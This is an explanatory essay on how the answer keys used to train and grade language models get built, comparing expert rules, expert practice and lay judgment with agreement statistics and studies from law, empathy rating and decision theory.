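# Expert rules or ordinary judgment: choosing the standard of correctness for AI models

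## What an answer key is and whose judgment it can record

An answer key, which researchers also call a gold standard, is the set of answers that count as correct when someone trains or grades a language model. In fields such as law, medicine, logic and grammar, experts have written rules that people can use to build a key. Ordinary people, most of whom have never read those rules, have their own sense of the right answer. Their judgments often agree with the rules, but where they differ, whoever builds the key has to choose which to follow.

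Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get $50." Paul does not mow the lawn. Going by what Mary said, did he get the money? *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) put questions of this form to 313 people in four languages (with euros for dollars), and the answer was "no" more than 88% of the time. In classical logic, however, Mary's sentence does not settle the question. "If p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so when Paul does not mow the lawn, her sentence is true whether or not he gets paid (perhaps he earned the money by tidying his room).

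Von Fintel (2001), in *Conditional Strengthening*, traces the example to a 1971 paper by Geis and Zwicky, where the sum was five dollars. Linguists call the step from "if" to "only if" conditional perfection. They usually treat it as a pragmatic inference, that is, something a listener takes the speaker to mean beyond the sentence's literal content.

Neither answer is a slip, but a test's answer key can list only one of them as correct. Morosi and colleagues chose "no," so the models that strictly followed the truth table lost a point that a logic teacher would have given them.

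### How human judgment gets into a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Its developers then train it further to answer questions usefully, a stage called post-training. Most decisions about correct answers enter the training at this stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, describes several ways this happens.

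The simplest answer key is the example answer. Someone pairs a question with a good answer, and the model learns to produce answers like it. In the early years people wrote these examples. Lambert reports that stronger language models now write most of them, though people are still needed for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Human judgment still affects a machine-written example, but less directly, through whatever shaped the stronger model and through the filters its users apply to the output. If the stronger model reads every "if" as "only if", a model trained on its answers will probably learn to do the same.

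A preference rating takes less effort to produce. The rater sees two answers to one question and marks which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. For the best-known models, these ratings come from professional workforces, usually hired through data vendors. These raters are professional in the sense that they are paid, not necessarily trained in a field such as law or medicine. Language models also supply ratings because they are much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human rating costs a dollar or more and a model's under a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not much skewed in any one direction, while a model's ratings are consistent but share the same slant.

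A preference rating records which of two answers a rater prefers, which is easy to mistake for a judgment that the answer is correct. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater picks the less wrong one, or both may be right. Raters also respond to length, formatting and flattery. Someone who prefers a crisp "no" to a careful "the sentence doesn't settle it" may hold a view about conditionals or may just like crisp answers, and the rating doesn't show which.

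Raters can only compare so many answers, so developers use their ratings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers no rater has seen. The standard version rests on a formula named after Bradley and Terry. Each answer gets a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

comes as close as possible to the choices the raters made. Suppose 88 of 100 raters prefer "no" to "the sentence doesn't settle it". The best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(88/12), or about 2 points in favor of "no". Now suppose the raters are 100 logicians and 88 of them prefer the other answer. The gap is just as large and points the other way. Reinforcement learning then pushes the main model toward answers that score well. By that time the key is a number, and nothing in the number shows who the raters were.

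Rubrics make more of this visible. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, for grading an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn a rubric into a reward, which is to score the answer on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add the results. A rubric for the lawn question might give three points for noticing that Mary never said what happens if the lawn stays unmown, and one point for clarity. A plain "no" would earn one point out of four. If the three-point criterion were instead "concludes that Paul was not paid", the same answer would earn all four. A model judge, which is a language model used to grade other models' answers, typically does the checking. Shan and Shao distinguish a rubric from a constitution, which is a set of general principles, such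 as honesty, that apply to every question. A rubric usually applies to one question or one field.

Rubrics vary in who writes them. For *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark covering chemistry, physics, finance and consulting, working professionals with doctorates, MBAs or equivalent experience wrote the criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria per question from the reference answers in existing medical and scientific datasets, so those criteria can be no more expert than the reference answers.

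That leaves benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with an answer key. Models now do much of the scoring, but Lambert notes that people still have to create the underlying labels. These people differ from one benchmark to the next. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) collects 20 datasets of human judgments, some from experts and some from non-experts. Several people often label the same item, and the makers of the dataset then have to reduce their labels to one. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a common method, which is to keep the majority's label and discard the rest, so that the key records a five-to-four split the same way as a unanimous vote.

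Choosing different raters can change many of the labels in an answer key. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a dataset in which two screened experts and two crowdworkers had compared the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the expert label differed from the crowd label 23.6% of the time, and on 9.2% of pairs the two groups named opposite winners. Those were the easier pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time, so there was often no single expert answer. The six models in the data ranked in the same order under both keys because the differences cancelled out in the averages. Jha suspects that they would not cancel out for a reward model, which learns from the items one at a time, but did not test this.

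Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a wider gap in 1,600 news summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. The two groups' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (between 0.01 and 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). One model judge correlated with the experts at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowd at 0.03 to 0.07, so its developer could truthfully report either that it agrees fairly well with humans or that it hardly agrees with them at all. Expertise may not fully explain the gap, because only the experts had a second round in which they saw each other's scores. The three model judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with experts, and Bavaresco and colleagues found the same tendency on graded ratings. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model judge agrees with humans unless they know which panel it was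 compared with. A panel here means a group of raters of one kind who judge the same items.

### The rule, the practice and the ordinary rater

Calling a panel "expert" does not fully specify the standard it applies. "The expert standard" can mean the codified rule, which experts have written down in a statute, a clinical guideline, a truth table or a grammar, or it can mean expert practice, which is what trained professionals decide when a case is in front of them. "The human standard" is just as ambiguous, because professionals are also human, and an ordinary rater, a person without training in the field, may record the manual's rules when working from a detailed manual.

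Kraus and Kroll recount an example of this last problem. Researchers who wanted to classify violence on television wrote a coding scheme so strict that their coders agreed closely. The scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as an action crime show. Few viewers would have grouped them together, and the coders might not have either if asked for their own opinion.

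*United States v. Collins*, a federal criminal case decided on appeal in 2016, shows all three standards applied to the question of what sentence a man should get. An Ohio jury had convicted him of receiving, distributing and possessing child pornography.

- The codified rule was the federal sentencing guidelines, which gave a range of 262 to 327 months.
- For expert practice there is the sentence that the trial judge, James Gwin, imposed: 60 months.
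- Ordinary judgment came from the jurors. Gwin polled them after the verdict, and their average was 14.5 months. The median was 8.

The middle figure, Gwin's sentence of 60 months, may not reflect the judge's own view, because a statute set that as the minimum. Two codified rules therefore applied. Judges may depart from the sentencing guidelines, which have been advisory since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, but they generally may not go below a statutory minimum.

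In practice, the case was apparently not an anomaly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* covers 66,036 federal cases from fiscal year 2025, and judges sentenced within the guideline range in 51.5% of them. The guidelines manual itself provides for some sentences outside the range, for instance when a defendant has helped prosecutors, but judges went outside the manual altogether in 31.2% of all cases and 57.1% of child pornography cases.

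The evidence is mixed on whether the sentencing guidelines match ordinary judgment. Gwin had doubted for years that they matched community values, and *Juror Sentiment on Just Punishment* (Gwin 2010) describes a wider study of jurors, run with several other judges, to find out. But Rossi and Berk, using a 1994 national household survey, found that the median sentences the public wanted were close to those in the guidelines. Jurors, unlike survey respondents, have sat through a trial, which may explain part of the difference, as may the mix of offenses. In any case, what ordinary people think is not fixed, and whoever builds an answer key on it has to decide how much the raters will know about the case.

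Keys written by professionals do not necessarily record professional practice. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark with expert rubrics for law and finance, one of the legal criteria is accuracy, and the standard for it is consistency with authoritative sources such as statutes, case law and regulations. Lawyers can write and apply such a criterion without anyone measuring what lawyers or judges usually do. The criterion records the codified rule. (Case law blurs the line a little, since it consists of past decisions by judges that have hardened into rules.)

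### Where a rule gets its authority

Codified rules also differ in why anyone should accept them as correct, and so in what it would take to show that one is wrong.

Almost nothing would show the truth table of "if" to be wrong, because the table defines a term. A survey in which every respondent read "if" as "only if" would not change what logicians mean by "if", although it would bear on whether the English word means the same thing.

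The sentencing guidelines have force because an authority enacted them. Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, which approves them, in a 1984 act, according to the Commission's *2025 Annual Report*. Someone who thinks a guideline range is far too harsh must still agree that it is the range until the Commission amends it or a court strikes it down.

In medicine, by contrast, a clinical guideline that recommends one drug over another is correct only if evidence ties that drug to better outcomes for patients. If a large, careful trial found the opposite, it would show that the recommendation was mistaken, even if many specialists had endorsed it.

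A descriptive rule of grammar, such as the rule that English adjectives normally come before the noun, summarizes how people speak, so ordinary speakers are the evidence for it. If they all began putting adjectives after nouns, the grammarian would have to rewrite the rule.

Rules can draw on more than one of these. A publisher's house style looks like grammar, but its authority is closer to that of an enacted rule. Congress told the Sentencing Commission to take into account the community's view of an offense's gravity, so the guidelines are enacted rules that ordinary judgment was supposed to inform. Working out what this implies for choosing a standard requires facts about each field.

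Someone setting or reviewing an answer key can first check that the conflict between the experts and the crowd is real, since two experts who disagree half the time can easily seem to clash with the crowd by chance. The next step is to find the cause of the conflict. The raters may have read the question differently, not known the rule, or known it and rejected it. This comes before choosing a standard because a badly worded question needs to be replaced, which leaves no choice to make. Once the standard is chosen, they can train the model toward it, grade the model's answers against it, and report the results. Naming the standard and describing the panel in the report lets readers tell whose judgment the score reflects.

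## Checking that experts and ordinary raters really disagree

Suppose five lawyers and five people without legal training read the same clause in a lease. Three of the lawyers think it allows a dog, and three of the people without legal training think it doesn't. This looks like a conflict between legal and ordinary judgment, but the two majorities would have agreed if one of those three lawyers had answered differently.

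A claim about experts and the public concerns two populations, and a panel is only a sample from one of them. The check has to separate real differences between the populations from the luck of who got asked. It goes in this order:

1. Put the same items, in the same words, to two panels. The instructions, the answer options and the other items around each one should match too.
2. Measure agreement within each panel. If the experts split evenly on an item, there is no expert answer for anyone to disagree with.
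3. Measure agreement between the panels, and compare it with the agreement inside them.
4. List the conflict items, which are the items on which the experts' key and the ordinary raters' key give different answers. Then put those items to fresh raters and keep the ones that still conflict.

### Three measures of agreement

Here is an invented example in which 100 experts and 100 ordinary raters answer five yes-or-no questions.

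| Question | Experts saying yes | Ordinary raters saying yes | Same majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | yes |
| 2 | 80% | 60% | yes |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | no |
| 4 | 30% | 20% | yes |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | yes |

Majority agreement is the share of items on which the majority answer is the same in each panel. Here it is four out of five, or 80%. This is the natural figure to use when the answer key will have one answer per item but, like a majority-vote key, it doesn't show how close each vote was.

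The correlation of endorsement rates keeps that information. An endorsement rate is the share of a panel that says yes. Call the experts' rate on an item x and the ordinary raters' rate y. Their averages here are 54 and 46, so the correlation is

r = Σ(x − 54)(y − 46) / √(Σ(x − 54)² × Σ(y − 46)²) = 2,880 / √(4,520 × 2,320) ≈ 0.89

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of rates rise and fall together in an exact linear relationship, which can happen even when the panels give different answers. If the ordinary raters had said yes exactly half as often as the experts on every question, the correlation would be 1, but the majorities would differ on three questions out of five.

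Cohen's kappa compares two raters, or two keys, label by label, and discounts the agreement that luck would produce. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of yeses but scattered them at random, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two raters each say yes to 50 of 100 items, they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.68. If each says yes to 90 items instead and they still agree on 84, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.11. When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can be low because the raters were careless or because the items were easy, so it helps to report the raw agreement as well. For graded scales, weighted kappa penalizes a disagreement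 of several points more than a disagreement of one.

### False conflicts from small panels

Suppose 60% of a population would say yes to some question. A panel of five people drawn at random has a yes majority when three, four or five of them say yes:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

So the panel gets its own population's majority wrong 32% of the time. Two such panels disagree when one has a yes majority and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 43%. A test of 100 such questions would produce about 43 "conflicts" between two panels from the same population. Adding more questions only makes the list of false conflicts longer.

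Two panels disagree less often when they have more raters, 26% of the time with 25 people on each panel and about 4% with 101. Smaller panels are enough when the population leans heavily toward one answer. If 90% would say yes, two panels of five disagree only about 2% of the time.

Keeping only the items on which a tiny panel is unanimous filters out many close questions, but panels can still disagree by chance on those that remain. If raters in a population split 60–40 on a question, two unanimous pairs from that population will contradict each other about 43% of the time. Jha's comparison of expert and crowd labels used pairs like these, so chance may account for some of the opposite verdicts there.

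An easy way to estimate how many conflicts arise by chance is to split one panel in half at random and count the conflicts between the halves. Real disagreement with another population has to produce more conflicts than that.

### Lawyers and laypeople on 180 disputes

Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, made this comparison with panels large enough to avoid most of the small-panel problem. The items came from 180 real court cases about the wording of statutes, contracts, wills and similar texts, and in each case the judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning. One item described a law against letting horses, mules, cattle, hogs, sheep or goats run loose on enclosed land, and asked whether it covered a turkey. The panels were 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 non-lawyers. Each person answered eight items, so each item had answers from about 105 lawyers and 200 laypeople.

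On average, 77.3% of lawyers and 74.7% of laypeople agreed with their own panel's majority. But on about one item in six, that majority was under 60%, so a different sample might have reversed some of the verdicts.

The panels' majorities matched on 146 of the 180 items (81.1%), leaving 34 apparent conflicts, and their endorsement rates correlated at 0.83. Martínez also compared subgroups within each panel, such as older and younger lawyers, or Democrats and Republicans among the laypeople. Their majorities matched on roughly 91 to 94% of items, so subgroups of the same panel differed on 10 to 17 items. This suggests that perhaps half of the 34 conflicts reflect something about legal training, and the rest are the kind of difference that turns up between any two groups of people.

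A per-item test can help identify which disagreements are real and which are due to chance. With panels of this size, a gap of up to about 12 percentage points in endorsement can easily arise by chance. If 55% of lawyers and 47% of laypeople say yes, the majorities differ, but the 8-point gap is too small to justify putting the item on the list. Testing 180 items at the usual 5% threshold would also flag about nine of them by chance even if the two populations were identical, which is a good reason to use the fresh raters in step 4.

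Mismatches were more common in one group of ten cases, where the court had treated a word of permission such as "may" as a command such as "shall", or the reverse. Lawyers and laypeople reached different majorities on six of those ten, compared with 28 of the other 170. The overall agreement rate of 81% hides this difference. Ten cases is a small sample, but the difference deserves attention because it points to a particular habit of reading rather than random noise.

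The lawyers' panel was also slightly closer to the laypeople than to the judges. The courts' actual decisions differed from the lawyers' majority on 37 items and from the lay majority on 41. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a single court's ruling is noisier than a vote of a hundred lawyers. Still, using the rulings as the expert key would produce a different list of conflict items than using the lawyers' majority.

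Ordinary raters have to be asked directly, even though having experts predict their answers would save money, because an answer key built from such predictions is close to worthless. Martínez tested this by offering $500 to the lawyer who best predicted laypeople's answers. Lawyers correctly predicted the lay majority in only 56% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. They were right 73% of the time about other lawyers, and laypeople were right 63% of the time about other laypeople. The lawyers seem to have expected more disagreement with laypeople than there was. If they had assumed that most laypeople shared their own reading, they would have been right about two times in three (a rough estimate from the agreement rates above).

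The 81% figure probably overstates the match between lawyers and the public. Martínez chose cases that a general audience could follow and dropped everyone who failed either of two attention checks, one of which was a heavily nested sentence from a drunk-driving law. The 14% of laypeople who failed presumably included some of those who would have read the items least like lawyers. Martínez acknowledges that tax or bankruptcy provisions might well produce a wider gap.

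Seven OpenAI models answered the same questions. GPT-4 matched the lay key most often and o3 matched the lawyers' key most often, each on 140 of 180 items. By average agreement with individual raters, o3 ranked fifth with laypeople and GPT-4 ranked fourth with lawyers. These models are old, and Martínez found the seven statistically indistinguishable, so the ranking is no guide to which model to use now. But changing the key can change which model comes first, and a score of 78% on 180 items has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so anyone who reports a winner should give both the key and the margin.

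### How well the experts agree with each other

Lawyers answering yes-or-no questions about a clause are an easy case. Many answer keys depend on graded judgments of quality, on which experts themselves may disagree widely. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and models on 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and the other tried to be supportive. The raters answered up to nine questions per conversation, such as whether the response validated the person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The 21 different questions came from four published or newly designed rating schemes.

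The three experts had a median weighted kappa of 0.58 with each other. Against the experts' median rating, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.60 and the crowd 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its question-by-question figures support 0.33.) The model was therefore about as close to the experts as they were to one another. A grader can't reasonably expect much more than that, even though 0.60 looks mediocre on its own.

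Matching the experts' median rating closely doesn't mean that the model beat the experts. The median of three expert ratings varies less than any single rating, so it is easier to match, and the model's prompt included examples with expert scores. But the crowd was compared with the same median and still fell well short of matching it.

Any comparison between the crowd and the experts also has to account for how much the experts agree with each other on each question. The experts agreed at 0.76 on whether a response tried to explore the other person's experiences, but at only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences. A crowd can therefore depart from a definite expert standard on the first question, but the experts barely share a standard on the second, so the sensible next step there is to rewrite the question. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality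 Annotation* (2026) notes a similar problem in translation, where low agreement among humans undermines a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human rater.

A common alternative is to treat the experts' median as the truth and grade everyone else with an F1 score, which combines the share of a rater's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the rater finds. Kumar and colleagues show that, on a graded scale, this score can depend heavily on how the ratings are grouped. For one question with a seven-point scale, one expert and the crowd had an F1 of 16 out of 100 when only exact matches counted. When the researchers divided the scale into "low" and "high", the same ratings gave scores from 45 to 95, depending on where they divided it. Someone could therefore use the same data to report a conflict or to deny one.

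Some of the disagreement between the experts and the crowdworkers was clearly real. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, a consistent difference that a correlation can miss. In one conversation the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One of four crowdworkers agreed, while the others saw it as validating, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding. The crowdworkers disagreed with each other as well as with the experts, and averaging their four responses would have hidden this.

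The size of the gap is uncertain. The crowd panels had between one and eleven people per conversation, so chance could have strongly affected their ratings. The three experts also co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another, which may have raised their agreement. On six of the nine questions for which the people being comforted had rated the responses themselves, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did (median kappas of 0.33 and 0.11). The researchers suspect that the crowd and the people being comforted were both rating generously. Even so, the disagreement between experts and ordinary raters doesn't show that the experts are right.

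The experts' level of expertise also matters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of grading long research answers, found that a model judge agreed more with near-experts than with deep experts. A loosely recruited expert panel can therefore make a model judge look better than a panel of specialists would.

### Whether the gap grows as models improve

Research from 2023 gave some reason to think that expert and ordinary ratings would diverge as models improved. In *Are Experts Needed?*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) studied reflections, which are short statements in which a therapist restates what a client has said. Nine counseling experts and nine laypeople judged whether reflections were coherent and fitted the conversation, with three people from each group rating every item. The two groups' scores correlated at 0.74 for batches with output from GPT-2, a model from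 2019, and at 0.44 for batches with output from the stronger GPT-3. In a commentary on the result, *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, co-author Reiter (2023) concluded that lay evaluation becomes less useful as the text improves, perhaps because the remaining faults are subtler.

That may be right, but part of the drop could be an effect of the measure. The experts called 38% of the GPT-2 reflections coherent and 82% of the GPT-3 ones. When most items get the same label, there is less variation left to correlate, and having just three raters per group makes the correlation noisier. Skewed labels can also distort measures of the experts' agreement with each other. Two experts agreed on about 72% of the GPT-2 items and 71% of the GPT-3 items, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, fell from 0.44 to 0.04. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that luck is an even split between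 the labels, fell only from 0.45 to 0.42.

Two findings in the study hold up better than the correlation. First, laypeople marked 19% of GPT-3's reflections as parroting the client, while experts marked only 7%, probably because a reflection is meant to restate the client's words. Second, the same 15 reflections by human therapists got worse ratings when they were mixed with GPT-3's output than with GPT-2's. Laypeople called them coherent 84% of the time in the GPT-2 batches and 60% in the GPT-3 batches. The experts' drop, from 82% to 73%, was not statistically significant. So if experts and ordinary raters see an item alongside different items, that difference alone can make their ratings disagree.

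Newer evidence doesn't support a simple trend. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between short passages by trained writers and by AI, without knowing which was which. When the models worked from a prompt, the two panels disagreed about writing quality. The trained readers picked the AI passage roughly 27% of the time and the general readers 57% (converted from the paper's odds ratios). After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each imitated author's complete works, the figures rose to 58% and 70%. With better output, the majority of each panel preferred AI, though general readers still chose it more often.

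Trained readers agreed with each other much more about the quality of the prompted passages (a kappa of 0.41) than general readers did (0.08, which is close to chance). Yet 516 people who hardly agree about any particular pair can still reliably prefer AI writing overall. Chakrabarty and colleagues could therefore say with confidence what general readers tend to prefer, but an answer key based on a few of those readers' choices for each pair would be mostly noise.

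Which features of the text changed seems to matter more than its general quality. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) examined why studies of AI fiction contradict each other and found that readers fall into groups that weigh features differently. One group, made up mostly of lay readers, emphasized readability and rich vocabulary. A new model that improves on those features but neglects the ones experts care about would widen the gap between the two panels, while one that drops its clichés could narrow it. A comparison of the panels therefore goes out of date quickly and needs repeating on the output of whatever model is about to be trained or graded.

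## Finding out why they disagree

Suppose a library bans food in its reading room, and a visitor sits there sucking a cough drop. A panel of librarians says the visitor broke the rule, a panel of ordinary raters says the visitor didn't, and new raters give the same result. The disagreement is real, but it could have any of five causes, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | In the library | Test |
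|---|---|---|
| The raters slipped | They skimmed the question and missed the word "reading" | Ask again, with more time and a reward for care |
| The raters lacked a fact | The regulations count lozenges as food, and the raters never saw them | Supply the fact |
| The groups answered different questions | The raters judged whether anyone should scold the visitor | Reword the question |
| The experts' rule is wrong or doesn't apply | The regulations exempt medicine, and the librarians forgot | Ask the experts to defend their answer |
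| The groups hold different standards | The raters know all this and think a ban on food is about crumbs | See whether the conflict survives the other tests |

Each test needs a comparison group that sees the original question again, because some conflicts will disappear by chance. If 8 conflicts in 100 disappear when nothing has changed, and 30 disappear when raters also get the library's regulations, the regulations account for about 22. Changing one thing at a time also helps, because a researcher who rewords the question and attaches the regulations together won't know which change mattered.

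Slips are the least likely cause of disagreement when the panels are large, because careless errors differ from person to person and mostly cancel out in a majority vote. Slips also explain little of why people depart from textbook rules in general. In *Individual Differences in Rational Thought*, Stanovich and West (1998) gave students a range of reasoning tasks and found that performance on one task correlated with performance on another at roughly 0.25 to 0.40. If the errors had been random lapses, the correlations would have been close to zero.

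### Rewording the question

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. About 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But someone who sees the two statements in one list could easily take plain "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. (The question about Paul and the lawn has a similar problem when raters hear "if" as "only if".)

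When Tversky and Kahneman added the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the share of people who broke the rule fell to 57%. The original wording therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent errors, and something else must have caused the rest.

Changing the question that raters answer can also affect a model. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) collected photos of dogs, clothing and meals, along with online comments, and wrote a rule for each collection, such as a landlord's ban on aggressive dogs. Some raters never saw the rule and reported only whether each item had certain features, such as whether a dog looked aggressive. The researchers counted an item as a violation if it had a banned feature. Other raters read the rule and said whether each item broke it.

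The raters who reported features produced more violations in all four collections than the raters who had read the rule, even though the rule is about exactly those features. The average gap ranged from about 8 percentage points for the dress code to about 20 for the dogs. Models trained on the feature reports predicted too many violations and were worse at matching the judgments of people who had read the rule. The choice of question for raters could affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset did.

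People seem to be more lenient when they know that they are accusing someone of breaking a rule. They may be showing mercy, or they may be reading the rule's purpose better, and the leniency alone doesn't show which. If lawyers judge violations while crowdworkers only check for features, some of their disagreement will come from answering different questions. Both panels should get the question that the model will have to answer.

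### Explaining the rule and asking again

Sometimes ordinary raters disagree with the experts because they have never seen the experts' rule. In the library example, attaching the regulations may be enough, but for many rules raters also need to see the argument for the rule. A rater's answer after seeing both is a revised judgment.

Most of the research on revised judgments concerns choices between gambles. The experts' rules there are axioms, which are basic requirements of consistency. Leonard Savage, a statistician, had proposed one of them, and at a conference in Paris in 1952 he broke it himself when the economist Maurice Allais gave him two choices to make. A common version of the problem uses 100 lottery tickets:

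| Option | Tickets 1–10 pay | Ticket 11 pays | Tickets 12–100 pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B but D over C, which violates Savage's axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either decision, and without them the two choices are identical. Allais thought the combination was reasonable because A guarantees a fortune, and the added value of a guarantee is lost when most of the tickets pay nothing. Savage thought it over, changed his choices to fit the axiom, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

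Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people a problem like this one. Those who broke the axiom then read Savage's argument against their choices, and those who followed it read Allais's. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. However, the sample was small and the money was imaginary.

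### Telling persuasion from pressure

Someone who changes an answer after an explanation may have understood something, or may have guessed what the researcher wants to hear. Slovic and Tversky's design controls for this because it includes arguments for both sides. If people are only trying to please the researcher, they should give way to either argument.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, point to a 2024 replication of that experiment with 147 participants and real payoffs. At first 60 participants broke the axiom, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it stopped after reading Allais's argument, so the total number breaking it went from 60 to 61.

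If the researchers had argued only for the axiom and the other 87 people had kept their choices, the number of people violating it would have fallen from 60 to 28, and most people would have seemed to accept the axiom once they understood it. The arguments did change how people violated the axiom, though. At the start, violations were split about equally between the kind Allais defended and the opposite kind, which has no obvious defense. By the end, 50 of the 61 violations were the kind Allais defended. Reflection seems to have removed many of the choices that had no obvious defense and made those with a reason behind them more common.

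*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts this approach with asking people whether they endorse a rule before they make any choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used the second approach with 110 people, mostly undergraduates, and six rules, including transitivity (someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C). With real money at stake, participants could have a later choice made by a rule or make it themselves, and about 85% chose the rule.

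The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Endorsing a rule made no detectable difference to whether people followed it. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict alone.

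To measure pressure, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to someone who chooses A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of people endorsed these opposites, but those who did went through the same procedure. The cases where their choices clashed with the opposite rule therefore show how often people change their choices to fit a rule that has little to recommend it. The researchers later ran a shorter online version with 500 people and a single rule, independence, which is closely related to Savage's axiom.

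| Clashes with | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six rules (468 clashes) | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites (124) | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online (471) | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online (216) | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The remaining clashes ended in some mixture of changes. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit the real rules more than twice as often as to fit the opposite rules, so pressure can't fully explain the changes. Online, they changed their choices to fit independence and its opposite equally often. Without the control, that 31% would have looked like people correcting their mistakes.

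Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory results one rule at a time. The difference between a rule and its opposite held up for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule says that someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, chicken and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta runs out. They retested this rule on 451 new people and found the difference again, though it was smaller.

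For some of the other rules, the laboratory data were too sparse to show much, since one of the opposites had produced only seven clashes. A lack of data can't be the explanation for independence, which had hundreds of clashes online. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people have trouble seeing when they have broken a complicated rule, even after someone points it out.

A rater who still disagrees after an explanation may not have understood it. A simple check is to have the rater apply the rule to a new case before asking for the revised judgment. Fatigue from a long session can also look like a stubborn difference in standards. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of clashes unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

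For an answer key, the control is to write an argument for each answer, similar in length and quality, without revealing which answer is in the key. Each rater then reads the argument for the answer they didn't choose. The conflict is resolved only if most of the ordinary raters agree with the experts once the raters have read these arguments.

Explanations may well settle more conflicts in law or medicine than they did in these experiments. People choosing between gambles are spending their own money, and they can fully understand Savage's axiom but still want the guarantee. A rater who learns that the regulations define lozenges as food has much less reason to disagree about what the regulations say.

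### Asking the experts to defend their answer

The experts may be the ones who need to revise their judgment. Stanovich and West tried to find out when in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making and the Understanding/Acceptance Principle* (1999). They built on Slovic and Tversky's idea that the better people understand a sound rule, the more willing they should be to accept it. If so, able and reflective people should follow the rule more often than others, and people should move toward it after reading arguments for and against it.

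The Linda problem fits this pattern. In *Individual Differences in Framing and Conjunction Effects* (1998), Stanovich and West gave it to 150 students. The 121 who ranked "feminist bank teller" as more probable averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, a US college admissions test, than the 29 who didn't. Higher scorers may simply have learned the rule in a class, but the pattern at least gives no reason to doubt the rule.

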